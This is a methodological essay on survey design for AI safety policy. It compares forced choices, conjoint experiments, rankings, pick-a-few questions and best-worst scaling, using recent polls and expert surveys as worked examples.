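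With a small sample, it may be better to ask each expert more than one question about the same practice. An expert who accepts a three-month delay could then be asked about a year, and one who refuses could be asked about two weeks. This narrows down each expert's limit, but the first amount may influence the second answer. The first amount should therefore still be random, and the analysis should check whether experts who were first asked about a long delay accepted longer ones.

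## Making respondents choose between rival policies

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two or more competing options. For example, a survey could ask experts whether governments should require an outside audit before each release, or let companies release at once and monitor the model closely afterwards. The answers would show whether experts prefer the audit to the alternative, which we can't learn by asking how long a delay they would accept for an audit.

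The share of respondents who choose a practice depends on which rival it is paired with. In the earlier model, the threshold for choosing a practice is now its rival's net benefit. With that model's invented figures, 98% agreed with an outside audit when it had no rival. If respondents' estimates for different practices are unrelated, 94% would choose the audit over an incident response plan, but only 7% would choose it over staged release. Staged release and the pause had agreement shares of 98% and 95%, but 83% would choose the pause over staged release.

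A company can adopt most safety practices together, so a question that makes respondents choose between two of them has to include a reason they can have only one. For example, a regulator might be able to enforce only one new rule next year. Without such a reason, some respondents will reasonably object that they want both.

### Three question formats in one poll

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, which the US nonprofit ran on 10 and 11 June 2026. Some questions asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement. Others described a single proposal, gave one sentence from its supporters and one from its critics, and asked respondents whether they supported or opposed it. The rest were forced choices between two approaches, although respondents could also answer "not sure".

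| Format | Proposal | In favour | Opposed, or chose the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree or disagree | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% | 6% |
| | Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% |
| | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| Support or oppose | Compulsory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
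| | Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Choice of two | Compulsory safety rules, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| | More safety review, or more focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| | Formal safety review, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| | Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| | Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |

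The plain statements had the most support, but their format may not explain the gap. An off switch is a different policy from government testing and may simply be more popular. The plain statements also came without any objections from critics. To isolate the effect of format, the institute would have had to present one policy in several formats and randomly assign respondents to them.

Formal safety review comes closest to allowing a comparison of the two formats. It had 65% support as a single proposal and 68% when paired against light-touch oversight. In the wording given in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), both questions described a formal review before release and mentioned red tape and slower innovation, but only the second compared it to the review of new drugs. The three-point difference is within the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points, so the paired format didn't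 make respondents noticeably more critical here, perhaps because they had already read the main objections in the first question.

Respondents can still agree almost unanimously when the rival policy is weak. When asked to choose between compulsory safety rules and no regulation, 78% chose the rules and 8% chose no regulation, so the rules won 91% of the respondents who took a side. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but a rival that only 8% choose does little to test how firmly people support the rules.

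### The same ban against two different rivals

The poll is more informative where it kept one option the same and changed the other. It did this for AI systems and for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. In both cases, the three options were safety rules, a ban and no new rules.

| Pairing | AI systems | Local data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules against no rules | 78% to 8% | 73% to 6% |
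| Safety rules against a ban | 66% to 21% | 47% to 38% |
| A ban against no rules | 63% to 17% | 57% to 21% |

The AI ban would outlaw systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. A newspaper could accurately report from this poll that 63% of voters chose the ban or that 21% did, because support depended on what they could choose instead. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

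The data centre questions give the cleanest comparison because both used the same wording for the ban: "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community". Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI-specific rules to data centres with safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that the full sample answered both questions, so at least a third of those who chose the ban over data centres with no AI-specific rules (19 of 57 percentage points) must have dropped it when the alternative included safety rules.

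It is less clear which part of the alternative changed their minds. The rules covered safety, security and transparency, but also job protections such as retraining, so some voters may have switched to protect jobs. As in Fathom's survey, asking the same people both questions may also have affected the answers. The fall would be too small if respondents wanted to seem consistent, and too large if they reacted to the contrast. The institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, but these two questions were not part of one.

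Asking about a data centre without offering an alternative gives a result close to the higher figure of 57%. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 61% of a nationally representative sample of 1,320 adult citizens opposed a local data centre. The samples and wording differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it's plausible that many people assume a data centre will have no rules when the question doesn't mention any.

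Three pairings are enough to rank three options. For both AI systems and data centres, respondents preferred safety rules to a ban, and a ban to no rules.

### Who chose the rivals

The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it has an interest in the results. Its press release *New Polling* (2026), about an earlier survey, states that voters "want lawmakers to act". A sponsor with a view on policy can influence a forced choice by deciding which rivals to include, even if the wording is unbiased. This poll never offered a milder binding rule, such as a duty to publish test results, as an alternative to required safeguards.

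The AI Policy Institute's publicity also slightly overstates its results. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that a data centre with safety rules has majority support, but its support was 47% when the alternative was the ban. The web version of the report describes the 57% as support for banning a data centre without AI rules, although the ban would have kept out every new data centre. To its credit, the institute published the full wording and results, so readers can check these descriptions.

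Another weakness is that respondents came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can't correct for other differences between volunteers and voters, and the margin of error doesn't include them. These differences matter more for the exact level of support than for the 19-point fall, since the same volunteers answered both questions.

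### Stricter rules or the lead over China

A question can also force a choice between two popular goals. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered US voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead in AI as a result. More Republicans chose regulation than opposed it, although their support was weaker than that of Democrats and independents.

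The firm had asked a similar question in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. A politician would have learned from two separate questions only that both goals, which may conflict, were popular. The forced choice also showed which one most voters would put first.

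Swartz's article gives no percentages for these questions, so the majority could be narrow or overwhelming. Respondents who accept "potentially" ceding the lead also aren't necessarily accepting its loss. Without the numbers, it is hard to tell whether the result conflicts with Fathom's conclusion that agreement breaks down when American competitiveness is at risk.

Answers here also depend on which rival policy the question offers. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between keeping AI from America's enemies while maintaining a strategic advantage, and giving developers the freedom to innovate. Voters chose the first by 71% to 17%. America's lead thus easily beat freedom for developers, but it lost to stricter rules in the Change Research survey.

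### How a conjoint experiment works

Real policies differ in several ways at once, so a single pairing can't show which difference decided the result. Some respondents to the data centre question may have cared about safety and others about jobs. A conjoint experiment separates these reasons by asking respondents to choose between policy packages whose features vary at random.

The researcher first picks a few features and a few possible values for each. For AI audits, the features might be who tests the model (the company's own staff or an outside auditor), who receives accident reports (only the company or also the government), and how long the release has to wait (two weeks, three months or a year). The wait is included as a drawback. These features make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible packages.

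A computer then draws two packages at random, and the respondent picks one:

| Feature | Package A | Package B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the model | An outside auditor | The company's own staff |
| Who receives accident reports | Only the company | The company and the government |
| Delay to the release | Three months | Two weeks |

An expert who wants outside audits, government reports and quick releases can't have all three here. The respondent repeats the exercise with several new pairs. If 50 experts each see nine pairs, the survey produces 450 choices between 900 packages. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

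| Feature | Value | Packages shown | Packages picked | Share | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | Own staff | 450 | 180 | 40% | (baseline) |
| | Outside auditor | 450 | 270 | 60% | +20 points |
| Accident reports | Only the company | 450 | 198 | 44% | (baseline) |
| | Also the government | 450 | 252 | 56% | +12 points |
| Delay | Two weeks | 300 | 186 | 62% | (baseline) |
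| | Three months | 300 | 156 | 52% | -10 points |
| | A year | 300 | 108 | 36% | -26 points |

Experts picked 60% of the packages with an outside auditor and 40% of those without, so the average effect of an outside auditor is 20 percentage points. Subtracting one rate from the other works because the computer assigned the features at random, so packages with an outside auditor had, on average, the same delays and reporting rules as the others. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines a feature's average effect as the average change in the probability that respondents choose a package when that feature changes and the others stay the same. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced this measure in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

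The 60% is easy to misread as the share of choices that went to an outside auditor over the company's own staff. In half of the pairs, both packages have the same tester, and the tester can't affect the choice. Packages with an outside auditor win half the time in those pairs. To reach 60% overall, they have to win 70% of the time when the testers differ:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%

Because the policies also differ in delay, the results can show whether experts would still prefer an outside audit if it took longer, which an endorsement survey can't. If the effects simply add up, an outside audit with a three-month delay (+20 - 10) does better than an internal test with a two-week delay, while an outside audit with a year's delay (+20 - 26) does worse. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of hiring, warns against treating differences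 between average effects as rates of exchange, such as how many weeks of delay an outside auditor is "worth". The experts who value outside auditors most may not be the ones who mind delays least. It is safer to look at the pairs that contained exactly the tradeoff in question, though in the example only about 25 of the 450 pairs would set an outside audit with a year's delay against an internal test with a two-week delay.

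### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to study what the public wants from AI regulation. They surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and published the results in July 2026. Each package specified whether the regulation would aim to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

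Each respondent chose between nine pairs of packages, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short text about the benefits and risks. The respondents also rated every package from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table shows the average effects on choice, in percentage points:

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of governments | International instead of national |
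| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | -5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | -5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | -2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | -1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | -10.5 | -4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | -2.9 | +2.9 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features, though the safety effects in India and China are small enough to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey software never paired two identical proposals, so the proposals in a pair differed on safety four times out of seven. This implies that when one proposal favoured safety and the other favoured innovation, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time overall, 65% in the United States and 69% in the United Kingdom. That is a clear preference, but far from the near-unanimous agreement in endorsement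 surveys.

The ratings of the same packages were much less revealing. Safety raised the average rating by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. The effect on choices was 27 times its standard error, compared with 15 times for ratings. People who like most kinds of regulation will rate most packages well, but they still have to pick one of each pair.

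Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained. Because the computer placed the features at random, this habit doesn't distort the average effects. It could distort the results if every respondent saw the same two options in the same order, so surveys should vary the order. The published wording of the AI Policy Institute poll lists the data centre ban second in the pairing where it got 57% and first in the one where it got 38%. A similar tendency to pick the first option would have helped the ban in the pairing where it got 38%, so it can't explain the fall.

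The study is less useful for judging what people would give up for safety, because its packages had no cost feature and didn't specify how much innovation would be lost under a safety rule. The packages also described aims rather than practices, so a regulator can't use the results to decide whether to start with audits or accident reports.

Experts might answer differently from these respondents. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the 1,632 people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. But people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI cared about safety roughly as much as everyone else. Neither group consists of AI experts, but the first result is a reason to ask experts directly.

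### What an average effect hides

The main criticism of conjoint experiments is that readers mistake a feature's average effect for the share of people who prefer it. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that a feature can have a positive average effect even when most people prefer the alternative. This can happen because the average combines how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

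Suppose that packages have two features, the tester and a short or long delay. Of the experts, 40% look at the tester first and always want an outside auditor. They pick 75% of the packages with an outside auditor and 25% of the others, an effect of +50 points. The remaining 60% look at the delay first. They slightly prefer the company's own staff, but this decides their choice only when the delays are equal, which happens in half the pairs. The effect among them is therefore half as large and in the other direction, at -25 points. The overall effect is

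0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (-25) = +5 points

The experiment would find a small positive effect for outside auditors, even though 60% of the experts would prefer the company's own staff if everything else were equal.

Opposite preferences can also cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers often take an average effect near zero as proof that a feature doesn't matter, when some respondents may like it and others dislike it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's results, for example, putting technology firms in charge had an effect of only -2.9 points across the seven countries, but the effect was -10.5 points in China and positive in Brazil.

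Defenders of the method reply that the strength of preferences should count, because real decisions are between whole packages. For example, nearly every expert might like audit reports to come with a one-page summary, but few would accept a worse package to get one. An average effect close to zero would correctly show that the summary hardly affects their choices. In a vote between two packages, a feature's average effect is the change in a package's expected vote share when it gains that feature.

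This reply is convincing if the aim is to predict support for packages or to find out which features drive it. It doesn't justify a headline claim that most experts prefer outside auditors. To support that claim, researchers should ask each expert to choose between an outside auditor and the company's own staff, with everything else the same.

### Running one with fifty experts

Lundgren and Tallberg had 128,151 choices to analyse, while 50 experts who each judge nine pairs supply 450. The testers differ in about 225 of those, so the 95% margin for the effect of an outside auditor is at least

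1.96 × √(0.25 / 225) ≈ 6.5 points

The real margin of error is wider because one person's nine choices are not independent. In Lundgren and Tallberg's American sample, where the survey weights varied little, the standard error for safety was about a third larger than it would be with independent choices. Applying the same correction to the example gives a margin of about 9 points for features with two values and about 11 points for the delays, because each of the three delays appears less often.

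With these margins, the effects of an outside auditor (+20) and a year's delay (-26) are clear, and that of government reports (+12) only just is. The effect of a three-month delay (-10) could be due to chance. The effects of outside auditors and government reports differ by 8 points, with a margin of about 12, so the experiment can't show which matters more to experts. Reducing the margin to 2.9 points, the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's two smaller effects, would take around 440 experts.

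Comparisons between groups would be the least precise. If 25 of the experts worked at AI labs and 25 elsewhere, the groups would have to differ by more than about 17 points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The experiment would also include too few choices to test whether features affect each other, such as whether experts accept a longer delay when an outside auditor does the testing. Respondents can handle more features (the hiring study gave its respondents six features and eight pairs, which earlier research suggests is manageable), but each added feature makes any exact combination rarer.

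With a small panel, researchers can learn more from a few fixed pairings that every expert answers. If all 50 experts choose between an outside audit with a three-month delay and an internal test with a two-week delay, the survey yields 50 answers to the same question. If 33 of them (66%) pick the audit, the Wilson interval runs from 52% to 78%. The interval is still wide, but the result is a share of experts, so readers don't have to interpret an average effect. Researchers can also ask for a reason after each choice, and 50 short explanations from specialists are worth reading in full.

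The designer has to decide in advance which few comparisons matter, because the number of pairings grows quickly. The seven practices that tied at 98% agreement in 2023 make 21 pairs. With that many, a ranking is quicker, as is best-worst scaling, in which respondents pick the best and worst options from small sets.

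## Ranking practices or picking a limited number

Respondents who would rate every practice highly have to prioritize when they put the practices in order or pick a fixed number of them. Best-worst scaling builds a ranking from many choices, each made from a short list.

One way to compare these tasks is to count how many pairs of practices each one puts in order. Twelve practices make 66 pairs:

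| Task | What the respondent does | Pairs put in order | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement ratings | Rates 12 practices | Few, if most ratings are the same | Ties at the top |
| Forced choice between all pairs | Makes 66 choices | 66 | Takes too long |
| Full ranking | Orders 12 practices | 66 | Arbitrary order in the middle |
| Picking four | Chooses 4 from the list | 32 | No order among the four, or among the other eight |
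| Best-worst scaling | Makes 18 choices in nine sets of four | 45 | Repetitive, and some pairs never meet |

Picking four of twelve practices shows that a respondent prefers each of the four to each of the other eight, which reveals their preference in 4 × 8 = 32 pairs. A full ranking reveals their preference in every pair with a single question, but only if they have a real preference between practices ranked next to each other.

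### Why full rankings are difficult

Experts often don't have such preferences. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round 2024 survey of 29 European experts on AI policy. The first round included several ranking questions. Some respondents found them difficult and considered many of the options equal, so in the second round the researchers asked for importance ratings from 1 to 5 instead.

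The ratings were easier to give but sometimes barely distinguished the options. When 19 experts rated five stages in the life of an AI system by how much the EU should prioritise them in regulation, the averages ran only from 3.8 to 4.1. If the experts thought the stages were equally important, the ratings describe their views better than a forced ranking would. As a compromise, respondents could sort practices into three or four tiers, with a limit on how many can go in the top tier.

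A low place in a ranking is also easy to misread. In their comments, several of the experts stressed the importance of citizen participation, but it came last when they ranked priorities for AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may have lowered its rank. The ranking can't confirm this because it doesn't record the experts' reasons.

Some published rankings are calculated from separate ratings, without asking anyone to choose between items. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security by promise. Its 53 experts rated how far they agreed that solving an area's problems would greatly reduce severe harm from AI, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied each area's two average ratings to produce the ranking.

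Experts rated only the areas they knew, which kept the task manageable but left few ratings for each area. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first. Its average importance of 5.00, from three people, and average tractability of 4.25, from four, were multiplied to give a score of 21.25. A fourth importance rating of 3 would have lowered the score to 19.1, level with fifth place. The researchers advise treating the results as directional.

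### Ten measures out of 27

In 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked experts both to rate measures and to pick a few. Their survey covered 27 measures that developers of the largest AI models could take against systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harms from such models. The measures came from the literature, including the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Before the 2024 survey, 15 workshop participants had rated an earlier list of 37.

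The researchers approached 303 experts in August 2024. Of these, 76 (25%) completed the survey and another 29 started but didn't finish. The survey was demanding, since rating 27 measures against four kinds of risk takes 108 answers. People from industry made up 17% of the experts approached but only 8% of those who finished.

The experts rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones), and harmful discrimination. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then picked the ten measures that they thought would together reduce systemic risks most effectively.

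The instructions told participants to imagine that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This made the answers more comparable, because everyone was judging measures that worked as intended. But it removed some of the main reasons for doubting a measure. An expert who thought there were too few qualified auditors had to judge audits as if there were enough. Several participants objected that a measure's effectiveness depended heavily on these conditions.

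Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement in their survey doesn't amount to endorsement. The survey left out costs and wider consequences, so an expert could agree that a measure would reduce a risk and still oppose requiring it.

Averaged over the 27 measures and four risks, 61% of the experts somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would be effective, compared with 85% who agreed with the average practice in 2023. The highest figure was 91%, for incident reporting as a protection for critical sectors. The lowest was 16%, for protecting democracy with unlearning techniques, which remove specific dangerous abilities from a model. The two surveys had different experts and lists, but it is also harder to agree that a measure will reduce a particular risk than that labs should adopt it.

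### How many picks are a lot?

Third-party audits before deployment were in 64% of the experts' top tens, more than any other measure. To interpret that number, we need to know how often a measure would appear if the picks meant nothing. An expert who picks ten of 27 measures blindly has a 10/27, or 37%, chance of including any given one. With 76 experts, the share would vary around that by chance:

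0.37 ± 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 76) ≈ 0.37 ± 0.11

A measure would therefore get between 26% and 48% about 95% of the time. The average across measures is also 37% whatever the experts think, because each expert picks exactly ten.

The 64% for audits is far above this range. Incident reporting (55%), whistleblower protections (54%), risk assessment before deployment (53%) and risk-focused governance structures such as a board risk committee (49%) are also above it. Five measures are below it, from restrictions on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) at 24% down to unlearning at 9%. The other 17 are within it.

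With 27 measures, one or two would probably fall outside the range by chance. A stricter range, which would contain all of them 95% of the time, runs from about 20% to 54%. Only audits and incident reporting are clearly above this stricter range, so the case for whistleblower protections and risk assessment is a little weaker than it first appears.

Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures and noted that more than 40% of experts had picked each one. This adds little support for the recommendations, because about eight of the 27 measures would pass 40% if every expert picked at random. Thirteen measures passed. Three of the eight recommended measures have shares within the range expected from random picking: red lines set by a third party (45%), outside review of a company's testing (45%), and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs (42%).

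The researchers also noted that more than half of the experts agreed that each of the eight recommended measures was effective, whichever risk they were considering. But the list leaves out releasing models in stages and devoting a significant fraction of staff and computing to safety, though each also passes both tests, with 41% of picks. It would be safer to read the results as a top group of four or five measures, a bottom group of about the same size, and a large middle group that the survey can't rank.

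The order is uncertain even within the top group. Audits were in 49 experts' top tens and incident reporting was in 42, a gap of nine percentage points. If experts' picks for the two were unrelated, the margin of error for that gap would be about 16 points.

The totals can also conceal disagreement between specialists. The published breakdown by field implies that 22 of the 29 AI safety experts (76%) picked third-party audits, as did 27 of the 47 others (57%). Only 2 of the 29 safety experts (7%) picked risk assessments before a company starts developing a model, compared with 24 of the 47 others (51%). The combined figure for these assessments is 34%, which could be mistaken for mild indifference across the whole panel. AI safety experts made up 38% of the respondents, and a panel with a larger share of them would have ranked the assessments lower.

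### Which measures moved

A measure's place among the picks could be very different from its place in the ratings. The table averages the agreement shares for the four risks and ranks all 27 measures both ways:

| Measure | Average agreement | Place by agreement | Share of top tens | Place by picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audits | 77% | 3 | 64% | 1 |
| Incident reporting | 81% | 1 | 55% | 2 |
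| Whistleblower protections | 71% | 7 | 54% | 3 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 79% | 2 | 53% | 4 |
| Banning high-stakes uses | 51% | 24 | 46% | 6 |
| Advanced information security | 53% | 21 | 41% | 10 (tied) |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 76% | 4 | 39% | 14 |
| Basic model access for vetted researchers | 72% | 6 | 36% | 15 |
| Unlearning techniques | 32% | 27 | 9% | 27 |

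The top and bottom of the list barely changed, but a ban on high-stakes uses rose by 18 places and advanced access for researchers fell by 10. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts may find the ban more effective alongside other measures. They add that the survey was complex and that inconsistent answers may explain some of the changes in rank.

Overlap between measures probably explains part of the change in rankings. Audits, outside review of testing and both kinds of researcher access all let outsiders examine a model or how a company tests it. Someone rating them one at a time can call all four effective, but someone with ten picks may feel that audits already cover most of what researcher access would add, and use the next pick on something different. The two kinds of access fell by ten and nine places, and outside review of testing fell from fifth to a tie for seventh. Counting the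 experts who picked both audits and researcher access would help test this explanation.

Places in the middle of the list depend on very few people. Information security appeared in 31 top-ten lists and advanced access for researchers in 30. With two fewer picks, information security would have come 14th instead of sharing tenth place. The ban's rise is harder to dismiss because it gained so many places, though its 46% is still within the range expected by chance.

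The experts were judging models of the GPT-4o generation, so the survey's findings on particular measures are now mainly of historical interest. Its design is still useful because the same people did both tasks.

### The number of picks matters

How practices rank can depend on how many each respondent may pick. Suppose 40% of experts think a pause is the most important practice and the other 60% would never choose it, while all of them rank incident reporting eighth. If each expert picks ten practices, all of them pick incident reporting and 40% pick the pause. If each picks only three, 40% still pick the pause but nobody picks incident reporting. Allowing fewer picks therefore favours practices with committed supporters over those that everybody finds acceptable.

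Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much tighter limit in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. One question asked which three of 24 AI risks concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. The researchers describe this as "dispersion rather than consensus".

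The top result of 27% can't be compared directly with the 64% for audits, because the shares expected by chance differ. If respondents picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would get 12.5% on average. The published percentages fit a total of 213 respondents, which gives a 95% range of about 8% to 17% for random picks. Weapons and cyberattacks, the top risk, got 2.1 times the share expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for audits. The experts clearly favoured this risk over most others, though nearly three quarters of them left it out of their top three.

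Respondents' picks distinguished between risks with the same average severity rating. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers each averaged 3.49 out of 5 for severity, but only the first two were among the five most-picked concerns, and those two were five points apart.

The two methods gave very different ranks to one risk, overreliance on AI and unsafe use, which came eighth by picks but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the picks may reflect what is prominent in the news or in other fields, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but picked from all 24. The picks may also include concerns that the severity scale didn't capture. A survey comparing the two methods should have the same people rate and pick from the same list, as Uuk and colleagues did.

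The question was about risks, and a regulator who knows which risk experts fear most still doesn't know which practice to require. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate study of how effective and feasible different mitigations would be.

### How best-worst scaling works

Best-worst scaling gives more detail than a pick-a-few question without asking anyone to order a long list. Jordan Louviere developed it in 1991, drawing on earlier work in mathematical psychology by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce, according to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017). In a set with practices A, B, C and D, a respondent might pick A as best and D as worst. We then know that A ranks above B, C and D, and that B and C rank above D. These two answers give the order of five of the six pairs, all but B and C.

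Suppose a survey covers 12 practices in nine sets of four, so that each practice appears three times (9 × 4 = 12 × 3). The order of the practices in each set should be random. One invented expert answers like this:

| Set | Practices shown | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Audits, capability evaluations, risk assessment, red teaming | Evaluations | Red teaming |
| 2 | Audits, security, whistleblower protection, emergency plan | Audits | Emergency plan |
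| 3 | Audits, notifying other labs, staged release, monitoring | Audits | Notifying labs |
| 4 | Incident reports, capability evaluations, whistleblower protection, monitoring | Evaluations | Whistleblower protection |
| 5 | Incident reports, security, staged release, red teaming | Security | Staged release |
| 6 | Incident reports, notifying other labs, risk assessment, emergency plan | Incident reports | Notifying labs |
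| 7 | Chief risk officer, capability evaluations, staged release, emergency plan | Evaluations | Chief risk officer |
| 8 | Chief risk officer, security, risk assessment, monitoring | Security | Chief risk officer |
| 9 | Chief risk officer, notifying other labs, whistleblower protection, red teaming | Red teaming | Notifying labs |

Of the 66 possible pairs of practices, 54 appear together in exactly one set, and the expert's 18 answers settle 45 of those. The remaining 12 pairs, such as audits and incident reports, never appear together, so we have to compare them through practices that have appeared with each of them.

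The simplest score for a practice is the share of its appearances in which respondents pick it as best minus the share in which they pick it as worst. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) uses this method, which gives scores from -1 to 1. For this expert:

| Practice | Times best | Times worst | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability evaluations | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
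| Audits | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Security | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Red teaming | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Whistleblower protection | 0 | 1 | -0.33 |
| Staged release | 0 | 1 | -0.33 |
| Emergency plan | 0 | 1 | -0.33 |
| Chief risk officer | 0 | 2 | -0.67 |
| Notifying other labs | 0 | 3 | -1.00 |

One expert's scores contain many ties, but most of them disappear when we average over a panel. With 50 experts, each practice appears 150 times. If the experts all answered at random, 95% of scores would lie between about -0.11 and 0.11, so a score of 0.30 would be clearly above average. The calculation treats one person's three answers about a practice as independent, so the real range is probably somewhat wider.

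Counting doesn't take account of a practice's competitors. Red teaming came last in the first set partly because it faced three strong practices. A choice model corrects for this by giving each practice *i* a value u_i. The probability that an expert picks it as the best in a set S is

P(i best in S) = exp(u_i) / sum of exp(u_j) over all practices j in S

Suppose the values in the first set are 1.39 for capability evaluations, 1.10 for audits, 0.69 for risk assessment and 0 for red teaming. Their exponentials are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the model predicts that 40% of experts will pick evaluations as best, 30% audits, 20% risk assessment and 10% red teaming. Reversing the signs of the values gives the predictions for the worst practice, which 48% would say is red teaming. In a real survey, researchers start with the experts' picks and use software to find the values that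 make those picks most likely.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores than rating scales when people judged how positive or negative words and phrases are. This is some evidence for using the method on AI safety practices, but people can judge a word in a second or two, whereas comparing an audit with an emergency plan takes thought and specialist knowledge. It would be worth testing both methods on the same panel of AI experts.

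More sets give more precise scores but tire respondents. *Gamification with Purpose* (2025), a survey on which game elements motivate people to learn online, showed each element six times in 15 sets of four, which takes 30 choices. Its researchers preferred the method to Likert scales because it forces tradeoffs and stops respondents from staying near the middle. At 20 seconds a set, nine sets would take three minutes and 15 would take five. Showing each of the 50 practices from 2023 three times would take 38 sets of four, so a survey would have to shorten the list or show each expert only some of the sets.

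### What an order leaves out

Rankings, picks and best-worst choices are all relative, so none of them can show whether the lowest-scoring practice is still worth adopting. If we subtract 5 from every value in the first set, all four exponentials shrink by the same factor and the predicted picks are still 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A list of four excellent practices could therefore produce the same answers as a list of four useless ones. A survey can fix this by also asking respondents which practices on the list they would require even if all the others were in place.

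Rankings also don't show how much better one practice is than another. First and second place are one step apart whether the first practice prevents ten times as much harm or 1% more. Best-worst values don't show this either, because they measure how consistently people choose one practice over another. In the example, experts pick evaluations as best four times as often as red teaming. Evaluations might prevent far more harm, or they might prevent only slightly more and most experts have noticed the difference.

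Limiting the number of picks doesn't make respondents weigh realistic costs either. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, paying people who find flaws in a model used up one of the ten picks, the same as halting development whenever a model crosses a red line. Asking respondents to divide a budget among practices allows for such differences in cost.

A more serious problem is that some practices are worth little without others. An auditor can't check a lab's evaluations for dangerous capabilities if the lab hasn't run any. If experts rank audits first and evaluations eighth, a regulator who can adopt only three rules still shouldn't require audits without evaluations.

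This problem appears in the results of the 2024 survey. The survey described the ban on high-stakes uses as requiring know-your-customer procedures, which are checks on who is using a model. The ban was in 35 of the 76 top tens and the checks were in only 22, so at least 13 experts picked the ban without the checks it depends on. They may have assumed that the ban included the checks, in which case the checks' low rank (22nd of 27) doesn't mean that experts would do without them. An expert in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues made a similar point about citizen participation, saying that it was even more important to define the governance mechanisms it would feed into.

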